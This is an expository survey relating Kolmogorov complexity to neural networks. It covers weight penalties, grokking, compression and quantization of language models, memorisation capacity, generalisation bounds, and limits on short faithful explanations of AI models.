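Penalising weights one at a time misses most patterns. For example, if weight number i equals i, a very short program can print all the weights, however many there are. In *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997), Jürgen Schmidhuber searched for such programs directly. His method gives short programs more running time than long ones, and it limits each program's time so that one that never stops can't block the search.

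*Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity* (Piepenbrock and Brugman, 2020) repeated two of the experiments. The network has 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, and adds up the weights of those that are 1. In the first task, it must count the ones, so every weight has to be 1. Three training examples are too few for ordinary training, which adjusts a weight only if its input is 1 in some example. After nine tries, the program search found a program of four numbers that amounts to "write 1 and repeat". In the second task, the network must add up the positions of the ones, so weight i has to equal i. After 16,733 tries, the search found a program of eight numbers that produces these weights.

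Both solutions were right for every possible input, but the number of runs the search needs rises steeply with program length. Searching all programs of up to four numbers took 74 runs, and searching up to eight took 34,341. Schmidhuber described the method as feasible only for toy problems.

### Small weights and short programs

Weight decay takes little enough computation to use on the largest networks. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves that weight decay is closer to a penalty on program length than it looks. The theorem concerns looped transformers. A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models. A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, with a little more working space each time, until it halts. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ and has a fixed maximum size.

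For any p of at least 1, add up |w|^p over all the weights w and divide by δ^p. With p = 2, the sum is the one that weight decay penalises. Let N be the smallest value that any looped transformer computing f can have. Then

N ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

which means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Each non-zero weight is at least δ in size and adds at least 1 to N, so there are at most N of them. Units that receive no non-zero weights do nothing, so we can delete them, leaving at most about N units. The program lists the remaining weights unit by unit. Recording how many weights each unit receives, and their values, takes a few bits per weight on average. Recording where each weight comes from takes another log₂ N bits per weight. Including the fixed code that runs the network, the program is about N log₂ N bits long,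 plus a multiple of N. K(f) can't exceed this length, so N can't be much smaller than K(f)/log₂ K(f).

The other half starts with the shortest program for f, which has n bits, and encodes it in a square table of weights with b rows and b columns, where k entries equal δ and the rest are zero. There are at least (b²/k)^k such patterns, so every n-bit program can have its own pattern if k log₂(b²/k) is at least n. Musat sets b to about n/(log₂ n)², and k then needs to be about n/log₂ n when n is very large. The non-zero weights are all equal, so their positions encode the whole program. A small circuit reads the table one entry at a time, using one pointer for the row and one for the column, and another fixed circuit runs the program.

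"Very large" is a serious restriction. For a million-bit program, n/log₂ n is about 50,000, but Musat's construction uses about 375,000 non-zero weights for the table alone. The two figures come within 10% of each other only for programs of more than 10^100 bits. A cleverer construction might need fewer weights at realistic sizes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists.

Most language models don't loop over their layers, though a model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back loops in a different way. For networks without any loop, Musat cites other results, including one that links the size of the weights to the size of a circuit.

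The theorem also covers only the best possible network, the one that minimises errors plus weight decay. Musat shows that this network gives nearly the shortest two-part description of the data if the penalty has the right strength, but the right strength depends on the length of that shortest description. Musat doesn't claim that gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method of adjusting weights, reaches the minimum. No method can always reach it, because the theorem holds for single strings as well as functions, and a program that found the smallest network for every string would estimate K(x) to within a factor of two for all but finitely many strings, which is impossible.

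Simple functions might instead be common among random networks, as simple outputs are among random programs. Musat's partial results count against this idea. As looped networks with independently drawn weights get wider, either networks with small weight sums become vanishingly rare or almost none of the networks ever output anything. According to Musat, earlier work on networks without loops found more support for the idea.

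### A short solution that training misses

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a penalty with a guarantee similar to the invariance theorem. They prove that transformers can have a measure of description length whose minimum is within a constant of the shortest two-part description in any other code, as the allowed time and memory grow. In their construction, most of the weights form an interpreter for a universal machine, and a list of numbers in front of the input holds the program. The network's description is then a constant number of bits longer than the program.

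That construction isn't practical to train, so the team also built a version that suits gradient descent. Like Hinton and van Camp's method, it uses noisy weights and several bell curves, which gives weights short descriptions if they cluster around a few values.

They tried it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Because the algorithm is simple, they could also set the weights by hand, using software that translates programs into transformers. The table compares that network with two that started from random weights.

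| Starting weights | Training minimised | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training answers | Correct on training inputs | Correct on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Errors only | – | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Total description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Total description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Guessing gives 50%, so both randomly started networks had learned little about parity beyond the lengths they trained on. The penalty strongly favoured the right solution, since the hand-set network's description was about 3,200 times shorter, but training didn't find it. In an even simpler task, copying the input, Shaw and colleagues saw the bell curves merge into one, which raises the penalty on clustered weights. They suspect this is part of the problem.

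The parity result is the clearest evidence here against assuming that training finds short descriptions. It comes from one toy task and one kind of penalty, but we know that a much shorter solution exists for this task, which we almost never know for a real model.

### Complexity during grokking

On some small tasks, training eventually reaches a simpler solution. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported an effect they called grokking, in which networks learning arithmetic sometimes memorise their training examples and then, much later, suddenly start answering new questions correctly.

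In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues measured how compressible such networks are throughout training. Their small transformers learned to add, subtract, multiply or divide modulo 113, where only the remainder after division by 113 counts. Each task has 12,769 possible questions, and the networks trained on 20% or 30% of them. In a typical run, the network got every training question right after a few hundred steps but took about 100,000 to get the others right.

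Compressing the raw weights reveals almost nothing, because they are full of random detail left over from the starting values and the training process. DeMoss and colleagues therefore simplified each network before compressing it:

1. Round the weights to a coarse grid, and replace each table of weights with a product of smaller tables where that saves space.
2. Check that the loss on the training examples has changed by less than a chosen tolerance.
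3. Compress the result with the standard tool bzip2.
4. Repeat with other settings, and keep the smallest file.

These files were 30 to 40 times smaller than files made by compressing the weights directly. They grew while the network memorised its examples and shrank when it began to generalise. Networks trained without any penalty on their weights stayed complex and never generalised.

One explanation is that a table of memorised answers grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the rule "add and take the remainder" stays the same length. An answer modulo 113 takes about 6.8 bits, so a table of answers to 20% of the addition questions takes about 17,400 bits. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), which also identifies the algorithm inside one such network, suggests a similar explanation, which it labels as speculation. On this account, a penalty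 on complexity eventually favours dropping the memorised answers.

DeMoss and colleagues call the change in complexity the central mechanism of grokking. Their comparison shows that penalties on the weights make a difference, but the penalties could cause simplification and generalisation separately. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) reports similar drops in several measures of complexity, but more cautiously calls its account a hypothesis and "not a proof about SGD", the basic form of gradient descent.

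The compressed sizes are only upper bounds, as with any compressed file. The complexity they bound is approximate, because the simplified network only has to match the original's training loss to within the tolerance. When the curve falls, the network may have become simpler, or its patterns may just have become easier for bzip2 to detect. The main experiments allowed the loss to change by up to 1. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability of the right answer could then drop from nearly 100% to a typical 37%. However, the curve rose and fell in the same way with other tolerances.

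Weight decay alone didn't guarantee a simple network in these experiments, because small weights can still carry a lot of information in their later digits. The most compressible networks were trained with weight decay, noise and a penalty that encourages weight matrices with simple structure. Even these were too complex to get a useful bound from a standard formula that uses description length to limit the error on new questions. With about 2,550 training examples, the formula gives a useful bound only if the network can be described in no more than a few thousand bits.

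DeMoss and colleagues reject the size of the weights as a measure of complexity, since a network whose weights are all 10 is no more complex than one whose weights are all 1. This is consistent with Musat's theorem, which concerns the smallest weights that can compute a function. A looped network with small enough weights must compute a simple function, but one with large weights can compute a simple function too.

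### Patterns in the bits of trained weights

Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, look for structure in the weights without checking what the network does. They round each weight to a whole number, usually 8 bits long. They put the first bit of every weight in one grid, the second in another, and so on, then cut each grid into four-by-four blocks.

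The method looks up each block's complexity in a table that other researchers made by running huge numbers of small Turing machines. By the coding theorem, blocks that these machines print often should have short programs. The method adds up the complexities of the distinct blocks, plus the logarithm of the number of times each occurs, and expresses the total as a percentage of the total for random weights.

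This total can be too low because it leaves out the order of the blocks, whereas the size of a compressed file is a guaranteed upper bound. A billion coin flips contain 62.5 million blocks but only 65,536 different kinds. Even at 100 bits per kind, the total would be about 7 million bits, under 1% of what is almost certainly needed to describe the flips. The total can also be too high, because the method misses patterns that link one layer of bits to another. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing networks of the same size, but they don't measure how many bits a network needs.

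In most experiments the percentage fell as networks learned:

- Networks that classified pictures of clothing became both more accurate and less complex when they had more training examples. When one of them began to overfit, its complexity rose again.
- In a grokking experiment modulo 97, complexity stayed high until the network answered unseen questions correctly, after about 1,000 passes through the data, and then fell.
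- The complexity of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, kept falling even after its loss had levelled off.

Training sometimes reduced complexity only slightly. In one comparison, trained networks with 86% accuracy still had 95.5% of the complexity of random weights. Across 100 trained image models, the reduction appeared in the leading bits of each weight, while the last bits remained close to random. The method therefore detected no pattern in much of the weight file.

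Complexity starts high in Bakhtiarifard and colleagues' grokking experiment, whereas DeMoss and colleagues found that it first rises. The difference comes from what each team measures. Random weights have no visible pattern, so they score near 100% on the block measure. But a network that hasn't learned anything has a very short description if only the loss has to match, because a network with all its weights set to zero would have about the same loss.

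Neither measure tracks K(θ). In the grokking experiments, a short rule generates all the questions, so a program containing the training code, a random seed and a step number can repeat the run up to that step and print the exact weights. Only the step number changes during the run, and a number up to 100,000 takes at most 17 bits. The size of the training code therefore sets nearly the same upper limit on K(θ) throughout the run, even while a compressor can barely shrink the network's 200,000 or so weights. During grokking, the descriptions that a compressor can produce without repeating the training get shorter.

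## How many bits does a trained language model need?

A network that has grokked arithmetic can drop its memorised answers, because a short rule produces them all. A language model learns from text full of names, dates and other facts that no short rule produces, so it may need far more bits. Nobody can compute the exact number, but researchers have looked for upper and lower bounds. Any compressed version of a model that still works gives an upper bound. For lower bounds, they train models on random data, which has no short description, and measure how much of it the models retain.

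### Exact compression of the weights

Language models commonly store each weight in a 16-bit format called BF16. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent (the weight's rough size as a power of two), and seven give the remaining digits. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, found that the signs and digits in recent models look almost random, but only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur. Some of these are far more common than others, so 2.6 bits per exponent are enough on average. Their method gives common exponents short code words and needs about 11 bits per weight. It shrinks the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, from 812 to 551 gigabytes and restores every weight exactly.

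*ZipServ* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates a limit of about 10.6 bits per weight for this approach. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) likewise finds that exponents carry only about 2 to 3 bits of information in various generative models, and uses this to compress 8-bit weights without loss. The 10.6-bit limit assumes that the method codes each exponent separately, so a pattern linking distant weights could allow a shorter description.

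The saving comes more from the number format than from anything the model has learned. Random numbers drawn from a bell curve and stored in BF16 also have exponents that need only about 2.5 bits each, so the method would shrink an untrained model about as much. Still, the size of the compressed file is an upper bound on the weight complexity K(θ), and therefore on the function complexity K(f) and the approximate complexity.

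### Rounding and removing weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small set of values, usually with a separate scale for each group of weights. With four bits, for example, a weight can take only 16 values within its group. The better methods keep rounding errors smallest where they would most affect the model's outputs.

*Sable* (2026), a paper about proving that a model's outputs are exactly right, compares Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with two versions that use 8-bit numbers. The third column of the table shows how often each version's most likely next token (a word or word fragment) matches the original's.

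| Version | Perplexity (lower is better) | Same first choice as the original | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 7.444 | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| 8-bit floating point | 7.480 | 94.8% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| 8-bit whole numbers | 7.572 | 92.4% | 81.8% | 94.2% |

The benchmark scores barely change, but the better 8-bit version ranks a different token first in about one prediction out of 20. It therefore doesn't compute the same function as the original, so its size is an upper bound only on the original's approximate complexity.

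The loss can be larger on harder tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite a test in which quantizing a small reasoning model and its intermediate results to 8 bits lowered its average score from 48.8% to 44.3%. Fan and colleagues cite a 4-bit format that reduced accuracy on programming problems from 56.0% to 36.2%. An approximate description that works on ordinary text may work much worse on long chains of reasoning, where one different token can change everything after it.

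According to *ShamAN-Q* (2026), quantization to four bits is well established and two bits is becoming practical. At two bits, the weights usually need further training to adapt to the coarse grid. *E8-QAT* (2026) describes a method for this training. The resulting 2-bit model solved 90% of the problems in a mathematics competition within three attempts, matching its 16-bit original. But the same method raised the perplexity of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 9.01 to 13.77.

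Chen, Ye and Jiang (2025), in *HBLLM*, reach 1.08 bits per weight. To go below one bit, a method has to describe several weights together. *BTC-LLM* (2025) first reduces each weight to plus or minus one, then replaces each block of weights with the position of a pattern in a shared list. If a block has 20 weights and the list has 4,096 patterns, each block takes 12 bits, or 0.6 bits per weight.

Pruning sets weights to zero instead of rounding them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that methods which prune a model in one pass consistently fail when much more than 70% of the weights are zero, although a slower method that prunes in stages kept models working at 90%. Reasoning models seem fragile too. With the best method in *OBC-Prune* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model was about 46% accurate when 70% of its weights were zero, and under 5% accurate at 80%.

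Removing 70% of the weights shortens the description by less than 70%, because we also have to record which weights are left. That takes about 0.9 bits per original weight. The remaining 30% of the weights, at 16 bits each, add 4.8, for a total of 5.7. Ordinary 4-bit quantization gives a shorter description. If we remove 90% of the weights, the total falls to about 2.1 bits per original weight, and quantizing the remaining weights would reduce it further.

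### Describing a model by its training

Quantization and pruning start from the finished weights, so the size of the result depends mainly on the number of weights. A model trained on only a few examples from a random initialization must have a short description, made up of the seed, the training code and the examples. But its weights look as random as any other model's, and rounding them too coarsely would damage its performance.

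Prequential coding, an older method, describes a model through its training data. The sender encodes each batch of data using the current model's predictions, then trains the model on that batch. The receiver decodes the batch and repeats the same training step, so both always have the same model. The total length is the model's log loss summed over the whole run. This encoding describes the exact weights, but also every word of the training text. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi et al., 2026) reports tests in which it took more bits than storing the model's 100 million weights at 32 bits each.

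Qiu and colleagues get a much shorter description from distillation, in which one model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. Each step of their method works as follows:

1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text, using a known random seed.
2. A rule based on the teacher's probabilities selects one batch, in such a way that it is a random sample of the teacher's own text.
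3. The description records the number of that batch.
4. The student trains on the batch.

Anyone with the training code and the list of numbers can repeat the student's training without the teacher. On average, each number takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which is the number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's text with the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. The list's length therefore depends on how much the two models' predictions differ, and doesn't include the bits needed to encode the randomness in the text. If the predictions are identical, the first candidate is accepted and its number takes close to zero bits.

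For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best use of a fixed amount of computation, the description takes about one bit per parameter. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to how many bits a model needs. When Qiu and colleagues compared models with the same loss, the larger ones had shorter descriptions because they learned more from each batch.

This length is an upper bound on K(θ) for the student, because the receiver can rebuild the student's exact weights. For the teacher, it bounds only the approximate complexity. Nobody has written out such a description at full efficiency, because the number of candidates to search doubles with every bit of divergence. Qiu and colleagues instead calculated its length by training the student directly on the teacher's text and adding up the divergences. The description may be longer than necessary, because it includes bits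 for things that the student learned early and later forgot.

### What a short description guarantees

A short description can also guarantee that a model will do well on new data. There are few short programs, so it is unlikely that one of them fits a large set of examples by luck. Suppose the model has a description of L bits in a code fixed before anyone saw the n training examples, and the loss on each example lies between 0 and Δ. If the examples are independent draws from one source, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

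expected loss on new examples ≤ training loss + Δ √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The proof assigns each program a failure probability proportional to 2^(−length). By Kraft's inequality, these probabilities sum to at most δ. With 100 million examples and a million-bit classifier, the guaranteed upper limit on the error rate is about 6 percentage points above the training error rate. If the classifier takes 100 million bits, the limit is 59 points above, which makes the guarantee nearly useless.

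For language models, it was hard to make L small enough. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first bounds better than guessing in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They restricted training so that the resulting model would have a short description, rather than compressing a finished model. The starting weights come from a random seed, and training adjusts only a short list of numbers, so the description has to include only that list. A fixed procedure expands the list into changes to all the weights.

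Their first bound treated each document as one example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), also by Lotfi and colleagues, counts individual tokens, which makes the number of examples much larger. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) then used ordinary 4-bit quantization on models trained with 20 tokens per parameter. In the version of its bound that Qiu and colleagues use, the amount added to the training loss is

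C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C,

where V is the number of different tokens, Σ measures how much the loss varies, and C is essentially L ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens.

With about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and four bits per parameter, this comes to 2.9 bits per token, leaving out the Σ term. With one bit per parameter, it comes to 0.9. Uniform guessing has a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so both guarantees are informative, but the shorter description gives a much stronger one. Qiu and colleagues found that their bound improved as models grew, because the bits per parameter fell. The bound got worse when they repeated the same training text many times, because the description grew faster than the training loss fell.

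The guarantee covers the compressed model's average loss, with its predictions slightly smoothed, on text from the same source as the training data. It doesn't cover other kinds of text or particular answers. A model may do well on new text even if nobody has found a short description of it.

### How much random data can a model store?

A model that has memorised random data can't have a very short description, because a predictor's length plus its log loss on a string can't be much less than the string's complexity. Suppose a trained model predicts a string of 30 million coin flips with a total log loss of 5 million bits. Any program that makes the same predictions then almost certainly needs at least about 25 million bits, which gives a lower bound on K(f) and K(θ). The bound also applies to approximate descriptions that predict the flips nearly as well. Chaitin's theorem rules out a formal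 proof of such a bound, but we can be confident in it here because we know the string came from coin flips.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used this idea to measure capacity, the largest amount of data a model of a given kind can store. They trained small models with the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a sequence contained 704 bits. To calculate how much each model had stored, they subtracted its log loss on the data from the total number of bits in the data. As they increased the number of sequences, the amount stored rose and then levelled off. One model with 6.9 million parameters stored 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences.

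The models stored an average of 3.5 bits per parameter when trained in 16-bit precision and 3.8 in 32-bit, so doubling the precision added little. Morris and colleagues estimate 3.6 overall. This is a lower bound on capacity, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most information.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier used invented facts to measure capacity. They generated up to 20 million imaginary people and wrote short biographies, in varied wording, giving each person's name, birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender. Excluding the name, each person's details contain about 47.6 bits. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. The models could also answer questions using these facts, so they had learned more than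 the wording of the biographies.

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) used random triples of the form "subject, relation, object" as facts, and a model had to get every one right. Two other papers used tests outside language. *Local Redundancy* (2026) covers time series and images, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses random labels.

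| Source | Data | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 repetitions | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 repetitions | 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples, larger sets | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| *Local Redundancy* | Synthetic time series | 1.7 |
| *Local Redundancy* | Synthetic image data | 1.0 |
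| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 |

Some of the variation comes from the amount of training. Morris and colleagues' models were trained on about 2 billion sequences in total, so each sequence in a set of 36,000 appeared more than 50,000 times. The tests also differ, because Morris and colleagues give credit for partial knowledge of a sequence, while Basareh and colleagues count only complete success. The wording of the biographies keeps changing, so a model has to store each fact in a form it can recognise in many sentences.

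A model's capacity per parameter also depends on which parameters are counted, and can look much larger if some are left out. Basareh and colleagues report that the number of facts a model can memorise grows exponentially with its width. In their largest test, a model with only 4,617 parameters in its layers learned 49,920 facts, which contain about 700,000 bits. At 16 bits each, those parameters can hold only 74,000 bits, so most of the information must be in the table that gives each entity its own list of numbers. This table made up 99% of the model, and counting it brings the figure back to about 2 bits per parameter.

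### Capacity is not content

Capacity limits what a model can store, but a particular model may contain much less. A large network trained only to print zeros has the same capacity as a language model of the same design, but contains almost no information. Qiu and colleagues' student models, at about one bit per parameter, are a less extreme example. If the capacity figures for random data apply to them, they are well below capacity.

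Training data also affects how much of a model's capacity holds useful facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part biographies with seven parts junk text, the models stored 20 times fewer useful facts, even though each fact still appeared 100 times. Adding a marker to the useful text shrank this reduction to a factor of two.

A model that already stores nearly as much as it can has little room for compression. Allen-Zhu and Li found that 8-bit quantization did no harm to models storing 2 bits per parameter, but 4-bit quantization cut this to 0.7 bits. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) found no measurable capacity left in trained models after quantizing them below four bits with the methods they tried. They also trained models from scratch with only three possible values per weight. At 25 million parameters, such a model had 1.6 times the perplexity of a 16-bit one but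 stored only 9% as much. Perplexity averages over every token, so it can hide the loss of many individual facts.

Three-valued weights can hold up to 1.58 bits each, so their capacity doesn't explain that 9%. The models learned the facts but lost most of them late in training, when the adjustments to the weights became smaller. Keeping the adjustments large until the last tenth of training let the models store 2.7 times as much.

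### A worked example with 8 billion parameters

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open reasoning model, has about 8.03 billion weights at two bytes each, for a total of 16.06 gigabytes. Zhang and colleagues' exact compression reduces it to 11.23 gigabytes. The other sizes below are calculated from the number of bits per weight. They leave out the scales that quantization also stores, which typically add a few percent.

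| Description | Gigabytes | Billion bits | Upper bound on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | 16.06 | 128.5 | K(θ) |
| Exact compression | 11.23 | 89.8 | K(θ) |
| 8 bits per weight | 8.0 | 64.2 | Approximate complexity |
| 4 bits per weight | 4.0 | 32.1 | Approximate complexity |
| 2 bits per weight | 2.0 | 16.1 | Approximate complexity, with a larger error |

If the figures for small models carry over, a model of this size could store 16 to 29 billion bits of random data, or 2.0 to 3.6 gigabytes. This is a rough upper limit on what it could memorise, not an estimate of how much it has memorised. We also can't assume one bit per parameter, as for Qiu and colleagues' student models, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Morris and colleagues mention was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is about 1,900 tokens per parameter instead of 20, so a description of its training would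 be longer.

Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, the upper bound of 29 billion bits comes to 0.002 bits per token, so a model of this size can't have memorised more than a tiny part of its training text. It could still have memorised a great many facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined contain.

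To find a lower bound for this particular model, we would have to test what it knows. A correct answer to a question about a random seven-digit number counts for about 23 bits, if the model couldn't have worked out the number from anything else. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the link between facts and size to estimate how many parameters closed models have from the obscure facts they can recall.

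### Can facts be separated from skills?

If most of a model's bits store facts, the part used for reasoning and writing might have a much shorter description. The model would resemble the phone book program, with a little code and a long list. There is some evidence that training can take advantage of rules that connect facts. Basareh and colleagues' models needed less width when some facts followed from others, for example when "A is a sibling of B" always came with "B is a sibling of A". But this advantage appeared only after careful tuning of the training settings. With the limited tuning of earlier studies, such facts took as much room as random ones.

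Morris and colleagues tried to separate memorization from generalization in models trained on real text. They counted text as memorized only if a model predicted it better than a stronger model trained on much more text. With enough training data, a model could complete passages from that data about as often as passages it hadn't seen, so its successes came from general knowledge of the language and the world. But this method separates the details of particular documents from what many documents share, so "Paris is the capital of France" counts as generalization because the stronger model predicts it well too.

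Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the division between memorisation and reasoning in the weights. They split the weights into components and ordered these by curvature, a measure of how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Memorised examples have a different curvature pattern from the rest, so the researchers could remove the components used for memorisation. The edited language models got worse at recalling facts but could still reason logically and find facts in a text they were given.

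The edited models also got worse at arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic, like recall, depends on narrow, specialised parts of the weights rather than on general mechanisms. If so, a trained model may use many special-purpose weights for a skill that a short program can perform exactly. The experiment therefore separates widely shared mechanisms from narrowly used ones, which only partly matches the division between skills and facts. It doesn't show how many bits the remaining skills need, because removing components from the weights doesn't by itself shorten the description of what is left.

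A model that can look facts up in a reference text doesn't need to store them in its weights. The relevant quantity is then the conditional complexity of the model's behaviour given that text, which could be much smaller than K(f). The combined size of the model and the text is smaller only if the text has other uses or stores the facts more compactly than the weights did.

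## Can a short explanation be faithful to a complex model?

An exact account of a model that has memorised millions of unrelated facts must contain those facts, so it can't be short. Two recent papers try to prove more generally that no short explanation of a complex AI system can be completely faithful. An explanation is completely faithful if someone could recompute the system's outputs from it. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) starts from the complexity of the model, while *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) starts from the complexity of its task. The main theorems are correct, but they limit exact explanations far more than approximate ones, and some of Rao's further claims are false.

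### Explanations as simpler functions

Rao treats a model as a function f and an explanation as a function g that approximates f. An explanation counts as interpretable if K(g) is at most some number k, which represents how much a person can take in. Rao measures the error of g either as an average over a distribution of inputs or as the largest error on any input.

For each k, some explanation of up to k bits has the smallest error. Plotting that error against k gives a curve that never rises, since a higher limit still allows all the shorter explanations. The curve also gives the length of the shortest explanation for a given permitted error, and this length is the approximate complexity of f at that error.

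According to Rao's "complexity gap theorem", any g that is simpler than f must differ from f on at least one input. If g and f agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) couldn't be larger than K(g). The curve therefore reaches zero only at k = K(f). The theorem is little more than the definition of K(f), and it doesn't establish how often g and f differ.

A short explanation may agree with a complex model on almost every input. Suppose a model outputs "no" for every 100-bit input except a million chosen at random, for which it outputs "yes". Listing the exceptions takes about 80 million bits, and almost certainly no program much shorter than that computes the function. Yet the explanation "it always outputs no" is wrong on fewer than one input in 10^24.

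Functions with no pattern at all are at the other extreme. Rao considers a random yes-or-no function of n bits, whose truth table has 2^n entries, and states that any explanation even slightly shorter than the table is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is false, because an explanation could store the first 60% of the table and, for the other 40%, always give the answer that is more common there. It would be wrong on at most half of that 40%, or 20% of all inputs.

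The mistake is in the last step of the proof. The chance that one fixed function matches a random table on three quarters of its entries is at most about 2 to the power −0.18 × 2^n. Rao multiplies this by the number of possible explanations. When the explanation length k is near 2^n, that number is far too large for the product to be small. The argument works for explanations of up to about 18% of the table's length. With 20 inputs, almost every function therefore needs an explanation of roughly 189,000 bits or more to be right three quarters of the time. This is a strong result about random functions, but it does not by itself apply to a trained model, which is not a random function.

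### Error and the number of inputs

Rao's next theorems concern smooth functions whose inputs are d numbers between 0 and 1 and whose output changes by at most L times the distance the inputs move. To explain such a function to within an error δ, we can divide the input space into small cubes and record one output value for each. The number of cubes grows roughly as (L/δ)^d. With two inputs, halving the permitted error quadruples the number of cubes, and each additional input multiplies it many times over. Rao infers that accurate explanations of models with many inputs must be extremely long.

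The grid gives only an upper bound, and a particular function may have a much shorter explanation. "Take the average of the inputs" is exact and just as short for a thousand inputs as for two. Rao also offers a lower bound, in which the error of a k-bit explanation is at least proportional to L × 2^(−k/d). Constant functions are a counterexample, because a very short program computes them without error. Even if the bound were true, it would only require a k of about d × log₂(L/δ), which grows in proportion to the number of inputs, not exponentially. With ten inputs, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 43 bits.

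A counting argument gives a correct lower bound on explanation length for most functions in a suitable family. With L = 1 and δ = 0.05 still, the space divides into 5^d cubes with sides of 0.2. Each function in the family is zero except for cone-shaped bumps of height 0.1, and each cube either has a bump in the middle or doesn't, which gives 2^(5^d) functions. Any two of them differ by 0.1 at the centre of at least one cube, so no explanation can be less than 0.05 from both. Each function therefore needs its own explanation, and almost all of these explanations need about 5^d bits.

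| Inputs | Cubes in Rao's grid | Bits needed for almost all of the bump functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 25 |
| 5 | 6.4 million | 3,125 |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 9.8 million |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10^33 | 9.5 × 10^13 |

So some smooth functions need explanations whose length grows exponentially with the number of inputs. But Rao also proves that an explanation never has to be longer than K(f), so about 112 billion bits are enough to explain any function that a 14-gigabyte model computes, however many inputs it has.

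Real inputs also fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Most grids of coloured pixels, for example, don't look like a photograph of anything. Rao shows that if inputs with a thousand numbers lie on a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent in the grid bound is 10 instead of 1,000. This makes the bound enormously smaller, although the table shows that it can still be large with ten dimensions.

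### Explaining one case at a time

A local explanation only has to match the model near one input, such as one loan applicant's data. It can't be harder to find than a global explanation, because any global explanation also works locally. If the model's output varies by no more than the permitted error within the chosen neighbourhood, a single number is enough, as in "the score is about 0.7 for applicants this similar".

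Rao claims that local explanations stay short in larger neighbourhoods too, with their length growing only with the logarithm of the neighbourhood's radius. The proof divides the neighbourhood into small regions and describes a program that returns the right value for each, but it does not count the bits needed to store those values. If a neighbourhood contains 1,000 of the cubes from the bump example, most of the functions in that example need about 1,000 bits to describe there. Local explanations are short when the neighbourhood is small or the function is simple within it.

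Many popular methods describe the model only at a single point. One reports the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. Another gives a counterfactual, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned 5,000 euros more". In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked how much these explanations reveal about a model. They start with all the functions the model might be, given what we already know, and keep those that match both its output and the explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining functions, as a group, are less able to fit random labels than the original set.

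By this test, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if all we know about the function is that it is differentiable. It can have any gradient at one applicant's data and still behave differently for someone who earns one euro more. Two other common methods fail similarly for decision trees of unlimited depth: SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs, and anchors, which looks for a condition under which the output usually stays the same.

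These methods become informative if the function is known to be smooth enough or the tree shallow enough. The developer can also guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a region around the point, as Rao's definition of a local explanation requires. Günther and colleagues doubt that today's methods are adequate without such additions for Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions.

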